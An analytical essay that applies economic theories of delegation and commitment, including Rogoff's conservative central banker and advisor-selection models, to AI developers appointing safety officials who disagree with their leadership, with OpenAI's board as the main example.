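# Safety officials who disagree with their leadership: when they make oversight credible, and whether outsiders can check

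## Why an organisation might appoint a safety official who disagrees with it

Organisations whose work can do serious harm often appoint a person or committee to oversee safety. A company may have a head of safety or a safety committee on its board, and a government may set up an agency with its own director. The people who choose this official are usually the ones whose decisions the official will examine, so they can choose someone lenient. This gives regulators, customers and the public a reason to doubt the oversight.

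Some organisations appoint a critic. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the AI developer OpenAI, gave a board seat to the safety researcher Paul Christiano and praised "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Such appointments need explaining because, in the standard theory of delegation, leaders who want their own way should appoint people who agree with them. The explanation matters to outsiders because only some of the possible reasons for appointing a critic give them grounds for trust.

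### Who decides whether a model goes out

When an AI developer is deciding whether to release a new model, the leadership are the chief executive and the board, who appoint the safety official and would otherwise decide alone. The appointee is whoever they give part of that decision to. At OpenAI, the relevant body is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports that the SSC has final authority over the release of new models. The OpenAI Foundation writes only that the committee "provides governance over safety and security practices", which could mean much less authority. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own safeguards, so an official might have a say at all of them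 or only at the last.

Preference divergence is the gap between what the appointee and the leadership would each choose on the same evidence. If a safety lead wants to delay a release because she has seen a test result that the board has not, showing the board the result may end the dispute. Divergence is the disagreement that remains once both have seen the same evidence. It can come from values (how much revenue to give up for a given cut in risk) or from judgement (how far an ambiguous test result points to real danger).

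A developer's promise to hold back any dangerous model is what economists call cheap talk, because the developer gives up nothing by making it and is not bound by it. The promise becomes a credible commitment if breaking it later would be impossible or would harm the developer. A costly signal is an act that reveals the sender's intentions to outsiders because an insincere sender would lose more by it. A developer that never intends to delay a release loses little by publishing a pledge, but stands to lose much more by giving a veto to somebody who is likely to use it.

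### The ally principle

The simplest model of delegation puts outcomes on a line. Here the line measures how cautious a release decision turns out to be, with higher points meaning more caution. The leadership's favourite point is 0 and the appointee's is b, so b measures the preference divergence.

The outcome x depends on the decision p and on a quantity ε that nobody controls, namely how much safer or more dangerous the model is than it looked:

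x = p + ε

ε has mean zero and variance σ². The leadership's loss is x², so a miss of two units is four times as bad as a miss of one.

The leadership cannot see ε. If it chooses p itself, its expected loss is p² + σ², so it does best by setting p = 0, where its expected loss is σ². An expert appointee can see ε and cancel it by choosing p = b − ε. The outcome is then always b, and the leadership's loss is b².

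So the leadership does better by delegating when b² is below σ², meaning the appointee's disagreement is smaller than the typical size of the leadership's own mistakes. Other things equal, it does best by delegating to an expert who shares its preferences (b = 0), a result known as the ally principle.

Suppose the line measures months of delay, and the leadership on its own would typically misjudge the right release date by three months, for a loss of 9 (three squared). An expert who always releases two months later than the leadership would like reduces the loss to 4. An expert who waits four months too long raises it to 16, so the leadership would do better with its own guess. But an expert who wants exactly what the leadership wants would do best, with a loss of zero.

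Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* gave the problem its standard form, in which a principal (here the leadership) decides how wide a range of decisions to leave to an agent (the appointee) who has better information but different preferences. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999) applied this kind of reasoning to the US Congress and its agencies. Bendor and Meirowitz's *Spatial Models of Delegation* (2004) then examined which of the usual assumptions the results need. Surprisingly few of the results need risk aversion, the dislike of uncertainty that the squared loss builds in. The ally principle, for example, does not need it, because when full expertise is on offer, b = 0 is the best choice under any loss that grows with distance from 0.

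They found that many more results rest on the assumption that uncertainty is the same whichever policy the principal picks. That assumption is doubtful for AI releases, because shelving a model, unlike releasing it, leaves the world roughly as it was. Suppose the leadership can always hold a model back, with a known outcome at distance d from its ideal. Its loss then never has to exceed d², so an appointee is worth having only if delegating to them brings a loss below the smaller of σ² and d². This makes delegation less attractive but leaves the ideal appointee at 0.

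Jo (2010) stresses in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* that whether to delegate and whom to delegate to are separate questions. The ally principle applies only to the second. Jo's example is a model by Huber and McCarty in which a legislature gives more discretion to an agency whose preferences are far from its own than to one whose preferences are close, but would still choose the closer agency if it could.

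It is hard to say how well the principle describes real appointments. Nobody has a proper measure of an agency's preferences, so researchers have mostly tested the principle indirectly, assuming that agencies are friendlier to a legislature when one party controls both the legislature and the executive. Consistent with the principle, Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress delegated less under divided government in the decades after the Second World War. According to Jo, however, Volden's study of state welfare programmes from 1935 to 1996 found no such link. The principle is best used as a benchmark for what a self-interested leadership would choose if no other factors affected the decision, and a departure from it is a reason to look for those factors.

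### Departures that need no audience

Often an organisation appoints a critic because the critic knows more than the other candidates. The principle holds "other things equal", and candidates for a safety post seldom know equally much. If an appointee also makes mistakes, with variance s², the loss from delegating becomes b² + s². With the numbers above, a leadership would prefer a critic who is two months too cautious but makes no other errors (a loss of 4) to a loyalist who knows no more than it does (a loss of 9).

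This case deserves some weight in AI, where the people who have studied loss of control the longest may well be among those who worry about it most. If a developer appoints one of them for their knowledge, it has to accept their worry too, and the appointment is not evidence that it wants anyone to restrain it.

If finding out the truth takes effort, an official who shares the leadership's hunch may also investigate less, because they have little reason to look for evidence against it. A mild sceptic can therefore be more useful, even to a leadership that doesn't care what anyone else thinks.

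Jo found a further exception inside the agency. In this model, a subordinate drafts the policy, and the head of the agency must spend time and effort to change it. The subordinate can therefore depart from the head's wishes by some distance k before the head finds it worth stepping in. Jo was writing about Congress and the civil service, but the same arithmetic applies to a developer whose product teams want to ship faster than its leadership does. A head of safety who shares the leadership's views will let through releases that are somewhat too early, by as much as k if the teams are impatient enough. If k is two months and the teams are that impatient, the leadership gets exactly the release date it prefers by appointing someone who would rather wait two months longer.

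*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows another, more technical exception. When the world can be in only finitely many conditions and the divergence is of intermediate size, the principle can fail for small changes in divergence. As the number of conditions grows, the best rules for delegation approach Holmström's. A verdict on a release may depend on a handful of possible findings, so the finite case is perhaps realistic. But the exception concerns small differences between candidates, so it would hardly explain the choice of an outspoken critic.

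In all these cases, the leadership gets more of what it already wanted, so none of them should reassure an outsider who worries about its aims.

### Departures that work through outsiders

In the legal paper *Delegating for Trust*, Stiglitz argues that Congress may delegate power to agencies to make decisions more credible, because administrative procedures make the reasoning behind them open and believable. The usual explanation is that agencies have expertise, but this leaves it unclear why Congress does not build up its own. The same question applies to an AI developer that appoints a safety official who disagrees with it, since a developer that only wanted to know more could try to hire experts who agree with it.

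A leadership that wants to be credible to outsiders has three reasons to depart from the ally principle. First, if it expects to be tempted later to release too early, it can commit itself now by handing the decision to someone who will not give in, much as Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Second, approval from someone inclined to refuse gives outsiders more information than approval from someone inclined to agree. Third, the appointment signals intent, because a leadership that planned to cut corners would have more to lose from it than one that did not.

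An organisation can make a credible commitment without appointing an opponent, because an incentive scheme can serve the same purpose as a critic's stubbornness. Mookherjee's *Delegation as Commitment* considers a government that cannot bind itself to a detailed policy on tax audits because the public can observe only the totals. If the government delegates the audits to a manager whose pay depends on those totals, it can do as well as if it could commit to the detailed policy. It cannot do as well by running the audits itself and promising to hit the same totals.

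Outsiders have to verify both that a critic really disagrees with the leadership and that she has power. A small extension of the model shows why neither is enough alone. Suppose the appointee's decision stands with probability q. Otherwise the leadership, having learned what the appointee knows, overrides the decision and chooses its own preferred point, 0. The average outcome is q × b, where b is the gap between the appointee's preferred point and the leadership's. A critic who would wait two months longer, and who gets her way a quarter of the time, delays the average release by half a month. The average is zero if either q or b is zero, so a powerless critic and an all-powerful ally both leave the outcome where the leadership wanted it. The average may also overstate a critic's influence, since a leadership will probably save its overrides for the releases it cares about most.

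The explanations based on information and signalling have the same problem when the official lacks power. Her approval tells outsiders little if she could not have withheld it. A careless leadership also gives up almost nothing by appointing a critic who cannot obstruct it, so the appointment is weak evidence that the leadership takes safety seriously. Christiano seems to accept the general point, since he asks the world to judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

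### Divergence, independence and expertise

Outsiders can rarely observe preference divergence directly, so they may rely on qualities that are easier to see, most commonly formal independence. In company law, a director usually counts as independent if he or she has no job with the company and no significant financial tie to it. OpenAI's *Our structure* names seven independent directors of the Foundation and lists the chief executive, Sam Altman, separately. This classification concerns the directors' ties, not how far their preferences diverge from the leadership's. An independent director may agree with the chief executive about every release, while a salaried safety researcher with stock in the company may disagree with him about most of them. Independence matters mainly once a disagreement exists, because an official who does not depend on the leadership for a living is freer to act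 on it.

In everyday usage, people call someone "independent" without distinguishing the person's opinions from their legal status. The OpenAI Foundation was describing Christiano's opinions when it called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate", but in the list of directors the word refers to a legal status.

In the model, expertise reduces s², the appointee's own errors, but doesn't change b. A highly skilled engineer who shares the leadership's appetite for risk will carry out the leadership's wishes more accurately. The ally principle recommends appointing such a person, but the appointment doesn't help an outsider who distrusts those wishes. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinctions in studying when people should hand decisions to AI systems. It considers how far the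 system's values depart from the principal's, how accurate the system's beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the acts available to it. For a human official, these correspond to divergence, expertise and power.

A legal duty could make a director more cautious than the executives would choose to be. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a concession from OpenAI that its directors must consider only its mission in safety and security decisions, and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, considers this the most important concession they obtained. But the duty governs the reasons directors may act on, and two directors who both obey it can still read the same test results and disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

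## Appointing a stricter official as a commitment

A government that wants the public to expect low inflation has a reason to allow higher inflation later. Once workers and firms have signed wage contracts expecting prices to barely rise, the government can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that looked best at the start is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, even though nobody's aims have changed.

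Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the problem with a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, dams are worth building to protect them. A government may announce that it will build no dams, but people know it will want to build them once they have moved in, so they build houses anyway and the government then builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that policy would have put less effort into inventing.

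The government in these examples goes wrong even though it is neither short-sighted nor hostile to the public. The problem is that people act on what they expect it to do before it decides, and by then it has no reason to consider how its decision shaped their expectations. This happens even if people can only partly predict the decision.

Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules. But as Rogoff points out in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, nobody can write a rule for every event. A vague exception for emergencies invites abuse, and a more detailed rule makes compliance harder for outsiders to monitor. The alternative is to give the decision to a person who can use judgement but feels the temptation less.

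### Rogoff's strict central banker

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can benefit from a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. A simplified version of the model has one equation for output:

y = π − πe + ε

Here y is output relative to its normal level, π is inflation, and πe is the inflation the public expected when it signed wage contracts. The shock ε has mean zero and variance σ². Output rises above normal only if inflation is higher than people expected or the shock is favourable.

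Society's loss is

π² + λ(y − k)²

The weight λ measures how much society cares about output compared with inflation. Society would like output to be k above normal, perhaps because taxes or rigid labour markets keep employment too low. This creates the temptation to inflate, because only surprise inflation can push output towards that level.

If λ = k = 1 and there is no shock, the loss is 1 when the public expects zero inflation and gets it. But once the public expects zero, the government can reduce the loss to one half by choosing inflation of one half. The public can work this out, so it does not expect zero. The government will match the public's expectation only if the public expects inflation of 1. Output is then normal, as it would have been with zero inflation, but the loss is 2. The government would therefore have been better off if it had been unable to break a promise of zero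 inflation.

Now bring back the shock and let a central banker decide, with a weight λ′ on output that may differ from society's λ. The public forms its expectation, the shock arrives, and the banker sees it and chooses inflation. Taking πe as given, the banker does best with

π = λ′(πe + k − ε) / (1 + λ′)

The public expects the average of this, which works out at πe = λ′k. Putting that back into the equations gives

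π = λ′k − λ′ε / (1 + λ′)

y = ε / (1 + λ′)

A banker who shares society's preferences (λ′ = λ) therefore produces average inflation of λk and no gain in average output. A stricter banker, with a lower λ′, produces less inflation but lets shocks move output more. Society's expected loss is

λ′²k² + (λ′/(1 + λ′))²σ² + λ(σ²/(1 + λ′)² + k²)

With λ = k = σ² = 1, the loss is 2.50 under a like-minded banker and 2.00 under one who cares only about inflation. The best appointee has a weight of about 0.31, which gives a loss of about 1.73. The table breaks each loss into its parts and includes, for comparison, a government that could bind itself to the ideal rule.

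| Who decides | Average inflation | Swings in inflation | Swings in output | Output below k | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded banker (λ′ = 1) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation (λ′ = 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Best available banker (λ′ ≈ 0.31) | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Ideal binding rule | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

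(Rounding accounts for small differences in the sums.)

Appointing the best banker achieves about three-quarters of the gain from perfect commitment. This choice departs from the ally principle, under which the government should choose λ′ = 1.

Rogoff's general result is that the best appointee is always stricter than society but gives inflation a "large, but finite" weight. A banker who shares society's preferences already responds to shocks as society would wish, so appointing a slightly stricter one barely worsens that response and clearly lowers average inflation. A banker who cares only about inflation lets every shock fall on output. A slightly less strict one would noticeably reduce those swings in output while adding almost no loss from inflation, because that loss grows with the square of inflation, which starts at zero.

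The exact optimum solves a fourth-degree equation. *Optimal conservativeness in the Rogoff (1985) model*, by Eijffinger, Hoeberichts and Schaling, gives an explicit solution. Their *Optimal Central Bank Conservativeness in an Open Economy* (2000) reports that the best banker is stricter when surprise inflation brings larger benefits and when shocks are smaller. The simple model behaves the same way. Doubling k, which doubles the temptation, lowers the best weight from 0.31 to about 0.14, while raising the variance of the shocks from 1 to 4 instead increases it to about 0.53.

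If shocks are large enough, a central banker who cares only about inflation is worse than a like-minded one. With a shock variance of 3, the losses are 4.00 and 3.50 respectively. Rogoff's own example is a country that needs sudden inflation to reduce the real value of its debts before a war. In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (2021), he argued that central banks had become dogmatic about inflation targets and that, by being slow to set the targets aside in 2008, they had made the recession deeper and longer.

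### From inflation to model releases

An AI developer can face a similar temptation. While it is building a model, it gains when others trust it to be cautious. Regulators may leave it to police itself, safety researchers may take jobs there, and hospitals or banks may build its products into their work. By the time the model is ready, many of them have already committed, and the leadership may gain from releasing the model a few weeks before testing is finished.

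In this model, π becomes the amount by which the developer relaxes its release standard, and πe the amount that outsiders expect. The gain k is the extra revenue or market position the leadership hopes to win by being laxer than outsiders expected. If outsiders anticipate this, they withhold their trust in advance, and the developer relaxes its standard anyway but gains nothing from it on average. A leadership that understood this would have a selfish reason to hand the decision to someone stricter than itself.

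The argument for choosing a person over a written rule also applies to AI developers. A developer can publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it cannot foresee every test result, and an exception for unusual circumstances is easy to stretch. The leadership would not want an official who refused every release, either. A new model might help defenders repair software that attackers were already exploiting, and an official who gave no weight to such benefits would delay it as long as any other model.

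The analogy is weaker on who bears the harm. Rogoff's government bears the same loss as the public, so the same appointee is best for both, but a developer bears only part of the harm that a dangerous model might do. Suppose the developer's leadership has λ = 1 while the public, which cares four times as much about caution, has λ = 0.25. With the other numbers unchanged, the leadership's best appointee has a weight of 0.31, but the public would want one with about 0.11. An official can therefore be stricter than the leadership, and appointed for sincere reasons, and still be laxer than the public would choose.

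Distrust may also hurt a developer less than it hurts a government. Workers who expect inflation demand higher wages, because inflation would hurt them. Customers who expect a developer to be lax about catastrophic risk may still buy its product, because most of that risk falls on other people. Unless some other group, such as regulators or the developer's own staff, reacts to expected laxity, the leadership has little reason to constrain itself. This seems to be the most serious weakness in the analogy. It implies that the commitment explanation is more plausible for a developer that depends on a licence or on scarce researchers than for one that depends only on sales.

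Competition can also make a strict safety official worse for the developer's business and less effective at protecting the public. Rogoff assumes that the government has a monopoly on issuing money, so a strict central banker doesn't lose business to a lax one. But a developer that delays a release may lose customers to a rival, and the rival may release something just as dangerous.

The limit on strictness is also less certain for AI. The squared loss counts errors on either side of the target equally, and a government can bring inflation down again after a mistake, but the release of a sufficiently dangerous model may be impossible to undo. If the worst errors all come from releasing too early, the best appointee could be much closer to the absolutist than the numbers above imply.

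### Whether delegation only moves the problem

So far, the appointed banker has had the final say. But after the public has signed its wage contracts, the government wants more inflation than the strict banker will allow. In the worked example, with the best banker in office and no shock, the government could reduce society's loss by about 0.24 by stepping in. If it could overrule the banker without penalty, it would always do so. The public would expect this, and the loss would go back to 2.50.

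Rogoff recalls that referees of his 1985 paper called an independent central bank a superficial veil that the government could strip away whenever it liked. Bennett McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) raised the same objection to incentive contracts for central bankers. If the government cannot be trusted to keep inflation low, it is unclear why anyone should trust it to enforce a contract meant to do so. McCallum wrote that such contracts "merely relocate" the motive for inconsistency rather than overcome it.

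Jensen (1997) modelled the objection in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, and Rotondi (2000) restates the model in a paper with the same title. The government announces a penalty that the banker will suffer for inflation, and the public then forms its expectations. Before the banker acts, the government may change the penalty, at a cost of φ times the square of the change. These "reappointment costs" represent everything that makes it awkward to go back on an appointment.

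With λ = k = 1, average inflation in this model is 1/(1 + 4φ). If the government can change the terms without penalty (φ = 0), inflation is 1, the same as without a central banker. If φ = 1, inflation falls to 0.2, and if φ = 10, to about 0.02. It reaches zero only if the penalty is infinite. So the objection is right that delegation cannot create a commitment out of nothing, but delegation does more than relocate the problem, because a moderate penalty for going back on the appointment removes most of it.

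Jensen's second, more troubling result is that appointing a central banker can weaken a government's incentive to keep its promises. A government that makes the same decision every year may keep them to protect its reputation. In the example, a government without a central banker will do this if it values next year's losses at least half as much as this year's. With a central banker and φ = 1, it must value them at least five-sixths as much. Reappointment costs keep inflation fairly low even after the public stops trusting the government, so losing that trust is a milder punishment. They also reduce the gain from breaking the promise, but by less. By the same logic, a developer has less to fear from a scandal if its safety official would still restrain it somewhat afterward.

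Rotondi objects that Jensen leaves out the banker's reputation. A far-sighted central banker may want to be known for keeping inflation low, whatever the government does, and may announce a target and stand by it. The government has to take this into account when it considers changing the terms. Rotondi finds that the costs of reappointment then need only be relatively high for the arrangement to be credible. A safety researcher with a long public record seems to have a similar stake, since quietly giving way could damage their reputation.

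Relocating the problem can help if it moves somewhere outsiders can see. Rotondi describes models by al-Nowaihi and Levine and by Herrendorf in which the public cannot monitor policy closely but can observe the terms on which the government delegates it. The public would notice if the government changed those terms, so the government can commit to them. Jensen replies that this result depends on assuming transparency, because a government could also change the terms in secret. In a developer's case, few outsiders can interpret a test report, but newspapers would probably report the dismissal of a safety official.

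McCallum's *Two Fallacies* also argues that a central bank may simply choose not to exploit the public's expectations, without anything forcing it to. In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, McCallum (2010) bases the case for central bank independence on timing. Looser policy begins to raise output and employment within two or three months, while inflation follows after one or two years, so an impatient policymaker will loosen policy too much. The remedy is to give the decision to someone whose position allows a longer view. The timing is similar for the release of an AI model if revenue arrives in the first quarter and harm much later. On this argument, an official who cares about exactly the same outcomes as the chief executive might still resist an early release because the official has a long, secure term in office.

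### Making an override costly

If the penalty for interfering matters so much, an organisation might set it deliberately. Susanne Lohmann proposed this in 1992. In her scheme, as described in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (Mihov and Sibert, 2002), the government appoints a strict central banker but can override the banker if it accepts a penalty. Overriding is worth the penalty only after a large shock, and the banker, knowing this, then gives way far enough to avoid an override. Lohmann showed that if the government can choose both the banker's preferences and the penalty, it does better than with any banker it could never overrule.

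The worked example gives an idea of the sizes involved. If the public's expectations stay where the best banker puts them, an override would gain the government about 0.24 in a year without a shock and about 1.5 after a bad shock of −2. A cost of 1 would therefore protect the banker in ordinary years. It would give way only when the shock was worse than about −1.4. (In a full solution the public would anticipate these overrides and expect slightly more inflation.)

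Some central banks have worked under rules of this sort. Mihov and Sibert cite New Zealand, where the government could override the Reserve Bank in an economic crisis, and Britain, where the Treasury could instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". They doubt that such clauses work as well in practice as in theory. A government cannot choose a banker's preferences precisely, and people will disagree about which circumstances are extreme, so an opportunistic government may use the clause in ordinary times. A developer's board would face the same temptation if it could overrule its safety official in a "competitive emergency". The board could discourage such misuse by agreeing to publish its reasons whenever it overruled the official.

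Strictness can also make up for some lack of power. *The Trade Off Between Central Bank Independence and Conservativeness* (Eijffinger and Hoeberichts, 1996) adds a measure of the bank's independence to a model with a strict banker. Suppose policy is a compromise in which the banker's weight on output counts for some share and the government's weight for the rest. A banker who cares only about inflation and has a share of 0.69 then produces the same policy as a banker with a weight of 0.31 and full control. With a smaller share, even the strictest banker leaves policy looser than the ideal appointee would. A leadership unwilling to hand over full control can therefore compensate by appointing someone stricter, but only if it hands over a large enough share and outsiders know roughly how large that share is.

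Mihov and Sibert propose a committee of two voting members with overlapping terms and no override. Some members always vote for zero inflation, while others would like to surprise the public with inflation, and the public does not know which kind a new member is. A new member who would like to surprise the public has an incentive to vote strictly at first, to gain a reputation for toughness, but will stop when a large shock makes strictness too harmful. The committee is therefore strict in normal times and flexible in a crisis, much like Lohmann's arrangement. For a wide range of assumptions, it does better than either a fixed rule or a single opportunistic policymaker. The government only has to set up the committee and leave it alone, but McCallum and Jensen doubt that a government will leave it alone.

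### Pay and targets in place of convictions

An organisation doesn't need an official with unusual convictions if incentives can solve the problem. Carl Walsh showed in 1995 that a government can remove the inflation bias by charging the banker a fixed penalty for each unit of inflation. In the worked example, the right penalty is 2 per unit, which exactly offsets the temptation to inflate and leaves the banker free to respond to shocks as society would wish. A banker who shares society's preferences therefore achieves the ideal loss of 1.50 under this contract, compared with 1.73 for a strict banker without one.

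A target can have a similar effect. If the government gives a like-minded banker in the example an inflation target of −1, the temptation raises average inflation by 1, to zero. The banker misses the target on average, as the government intended. *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (Svensson, 1995) finds that, in a richer model, the best target removes the bias but leaves inflation too variable. Giving that target to one of Rogoff's strict bankers also removes the excess variability, so convictions and incentives can complement each other.

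Contracts work only on people who want the reward, a weakness that strict appointees don't share. In *Central Banker Contracts, Incomplete Information, and Monetary Policy Surprises* (Chortareas and Miller, 2002), the right penalty is inversely proportional to how much the banker cares about it. A banker who cares only about the public good ignores the contract and inflates as before. Many people who go into AI safety presumably do so for reasons other than money, so a bonus for caution might have little effect on them. But for the same reason, a developer may find it hard to buy off an official who is cautious out of conviction.

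Explicit contracts of Walsh's kind are also rare, as Mihov and Sibert note, and they need a government that will enforce them. *Rogoff's "Conservative" Central Banker Restored* (Herrendorf and Lockwood, 1997) adds a reason to appoint a strict banker even when contracts and targets are available. In its model, wage setters learn something about the coming shock before they sign their wage contracts, so the temptation to inflate varies from period to period, and the public knows it. A penalty fixed in advance can offset the average temptation, but it is too small in some periods and too large in others. A stricter banker responds less to the temptation whatever its size.

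This suits an AI developer fairly well. The pressure to release early depends on what rivals have just launched and how much money the company needs to raise, and nobody could write a pay scheme that adjusted to each event. Mookherjee's scheme for tax audits works because the manager's pay depends on totals that the public can observe. It is harder to say what a developer should measure to reward its safety official for disasters that did not happen.

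### Who would stop the leadership from interfering

Rogoff suggested that legislative procedure could make it difficult to interfere with a central bank, because committee hearings and debates delay any attempt to reverse its decisions. But he recognized that if every legislator wanted a decision reversed, nobody would use the procedural rights that cause the delay. The delay therefore depends on people who would lose from the reversal, such as lenders, whose loans inflation makes less valuable. Rogoff admitted that nobody had yet worked out a satisfactory theory of this.

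Political scientists have since developed the idea using the concept of a veto player, anyone whose consent is needed to change a policy. In *The Limits of Delegation* (2003), Philip Keefer and David Stasavage argue that an independent central bank makes a promise of low inflation credible only where overruling the bank would require agreement from several veto players with different interests. Where one party controls everything, the bank's legal independence lasts only as long as that party wants it to. Comparing countries, they found that central bank independence was associated with lower inflation where governments faced more checks.

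Adam Posen's 1995 work, which Rotondi cites, points in the same direction. Posen found no support for the claim that legal independence by itself makes a promise of low inflation more believable. He concluded that independence also needs a coalition in society to defend it, chiefly the financial industry. Other economists have disputed his findings. Rogoff thinks independence played the largest role in the worldwide fall in inflation, because inflation fell in one country after another at about the time each made its central bank more independent. The timing is some evidence for this, but a public that has come to hate inflation may well demand both an independent bank and lower inflation, so the timing doesn't settle how much the law contributed.

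Whether appointing a strict safety official commits a developer's leadership depends on what would happen if they tried to remove her for causing them trouble. If the chief executive in effect chooses the whole board, the official may have formal protection that nobody will enforce. She is better protected if her removal requires the consent of someone with different interests, such as a regulator, or if senior researchers would leave in protest. An official appointed without such allies depends on the goodwill of the people she is supposed to restrain.

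### Trustees and agents

Giandomenico Majone, who studied delegation in the European Union, drew a more general lesson in *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001). In ordinary delegation, a leadership wants an agent who will do what it would have done with more time or knowledge, so the ally principle applies. When a leadership delegates to gain credibility, an agent who shares its preferences and takes its instructions doesn't help, because the agent will give in to the same temptations. Under what Majone calls a fiduciary logic, the leadership should instead hand its powers in that area to a trustee who has different preferences and is free to act on them.

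*The Political Evolution of Principal-Agent Models* (2005), Gary Miller's review of how political science had used the theory of delegation, similarly argues that credibility requires an appointee who does not share the leadership's preferences and whom it cannot easily control. The theory was first concerned with agents who might shirk or pursue their own ends, so it looked for ways to make them do what their leaders wanted. But when a leadership needs to make a credible commitment, the danger comes from the leadership itself, and tools that make an agent more responsive, such as bonuses and the threat of dismissal, do harm.

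This is too strong if taken literally, because Walsh's contract makes a like-minded banker credible and McCallum's argument requires only an official with a longer horizon. It holds if "preferences" covers whatever the official would choose at the moment of decision, for any reason. An official who shares the chief executive's values but has a ten-year term and no stock options may refuse a release that the chief executive would approve, and the commitment depends on that refusal.

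The fiduciary arrangement has a drawback that applies to both Rogoff's banker and Majone's trustee. If a leadership cannot easily overrule its official when it is tempted to, it will also find it hard to correct her when she is wrong. A company that reserves the right to step in for genuine mistakes has to persuade outsiders that it will not call every inconvenient refusal a mistake.

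## What a sceptic's approval tells outsiders

A critic's verdicts can also make an organisation more believable. Outsiders who never see a developer's test results may still learn that someone who has seen them approved the release. How much they should conclude from that approval depends on how readily that person gives it.

### A strict reviewer and a friendly one

Suppose outsiders think there is a 70% chance that a new model is safe. A strict reviewer would approve 60% of safe models and 2% of unsafe ones, while a friendly reviewer would approve 98% and 50%. Out of 1,000 such models, 700 are safe and 300 unsafe. The strict reviewer approves 420 safe models and 6 unsafe ones, so a model with her approval has a 420 in 426 chance of being safe, or about 99%. The table gives the same calculation for each verdict.

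| | Strict reviewer | Friendly reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models approved | 420 of 700 | 686 of 700 |
| Unsafe models approved | 6 of 300 | 150 of 300 |
| Chance that an approved model is safe | 99% | 82% |
| Chance that a refused model is safe | 49% | 9% |

The strict reviewer's approval and the friendly reviewer's refusal are the informative verdicts. The strict reviewer is 30 times as likely to approve a safe model as an unsafe one, while the friendly reviewer is only about twice as likely. The strict reviewer's approval can therefore persuade even people who start out suspicious. Someone who gave the model a 30% chance of being safe should raise that estimate to 93% after the strict reviewer's approval, but only to 46% after the friendly reviewer's.

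If test scores follow bell curves, the two reviewers could be about equally good at telling safe models from unsafe ones and still produce roughly these approval rates by setting different pass marks. If the reviewer's verdict decides whether a model is released, the strict reviewer lets through 144 fewer unsafe models per thousand but holds back 266 more safe ones. She is the better choice only if releasing an unsafe model does nearly twice as much harm as holding back a safe one, or more.

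Outsiders also need to know which kind of reviewer they have. If they think the two kinds equally likely, approval raises the probability of safety to only 88%, partly because it also makes them suspect, with odds of about two to one, that the reviewer is friendly. Refusal lowers the probability to 40%. A leadership that appoints a real sceptic therefore loses much of the benefit if outsiders don't recognise her as one. It may also lose that benefit if a committee such as OpenAI's SSC announces only a joint decision, because outsiders can't tell whether the most sceptical member agreed.

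### Whose mind the advice has to change

In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), Randall Calvert argued that a leader who already favours a project gains only from advice that might change her mind. An adviser who usually likes such projects is well placed to give it, because his objection would be a surprise. Calvert concluded that a rational leader should sometimes engage in "selective exposure", the habit of consulting sources that share one's leanings. Myers applied the idea to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998) and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

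In the reviewer example, a chief executive might plan to release the model unless the chance that it is safe falls below 40%. The strict reviewer's refusal leaves the chance at 49%, so the executive would go ahead whatever she said, but the friendly reviewer's refusal would stop the release. A hospital might use the model only if it is 95% sure that the model is safe. Of the two reviewers, only the strict one could persuade it. So a leadership that wants advice for its own use has another reason to appoint an ally, while a leadership that needs to convince the hospital has a reason to appoint a sceptic.

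Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, put both motives into one model. A policymaker chooses an adviser, the adviser learns how good a project is and recommends for or against it, and parliament must then agree. In a simplified version applied to AI, a release is worth 0.5 + ε to the leadership and −0.4 + ε to a regulator who must consent to it. Only the adviser sees ε, which is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1.

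An adviser who shares the leadership's view recommends release whenever ε is above −0.5. The regulator can work out that ε then averages 0.25, which does not make up for the −0.4, so it refuses. A stricter adviser, for whom a release is worth 0.2 + ε, recommends release only when ε is above −0.2. The average is then 0.4, just enough for the regulator to agree. The leadership gets 0.54 on average with the stricter adviser and nothing with the first. If it did not need anyone's consent, it would get 0.56 with the first adviser.

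The leadership has no reason to choose an adviser stricter than this. The regulator would prefer one who shares its own view, at −0.4, but gets one just strict enough to win its consent, and on average it gains nothing from the releases it allows. An appointment made to persuade outsiders can therefore succeed while nearly all the benefit goes to the leadership.

Letterie and Swank point out that parliament has an incentive to seem more hostile to the project than it is, because this pushes the policymaker towards a stricter adviser. But parliament should also be predictable, because the less sure the policymaker is of its views, the closer the best adviser's views are to the policymaker's own. By the same reasoning, a regulator that wants developers to appoint strict officials should be demanding and make clear what would satisfy it.

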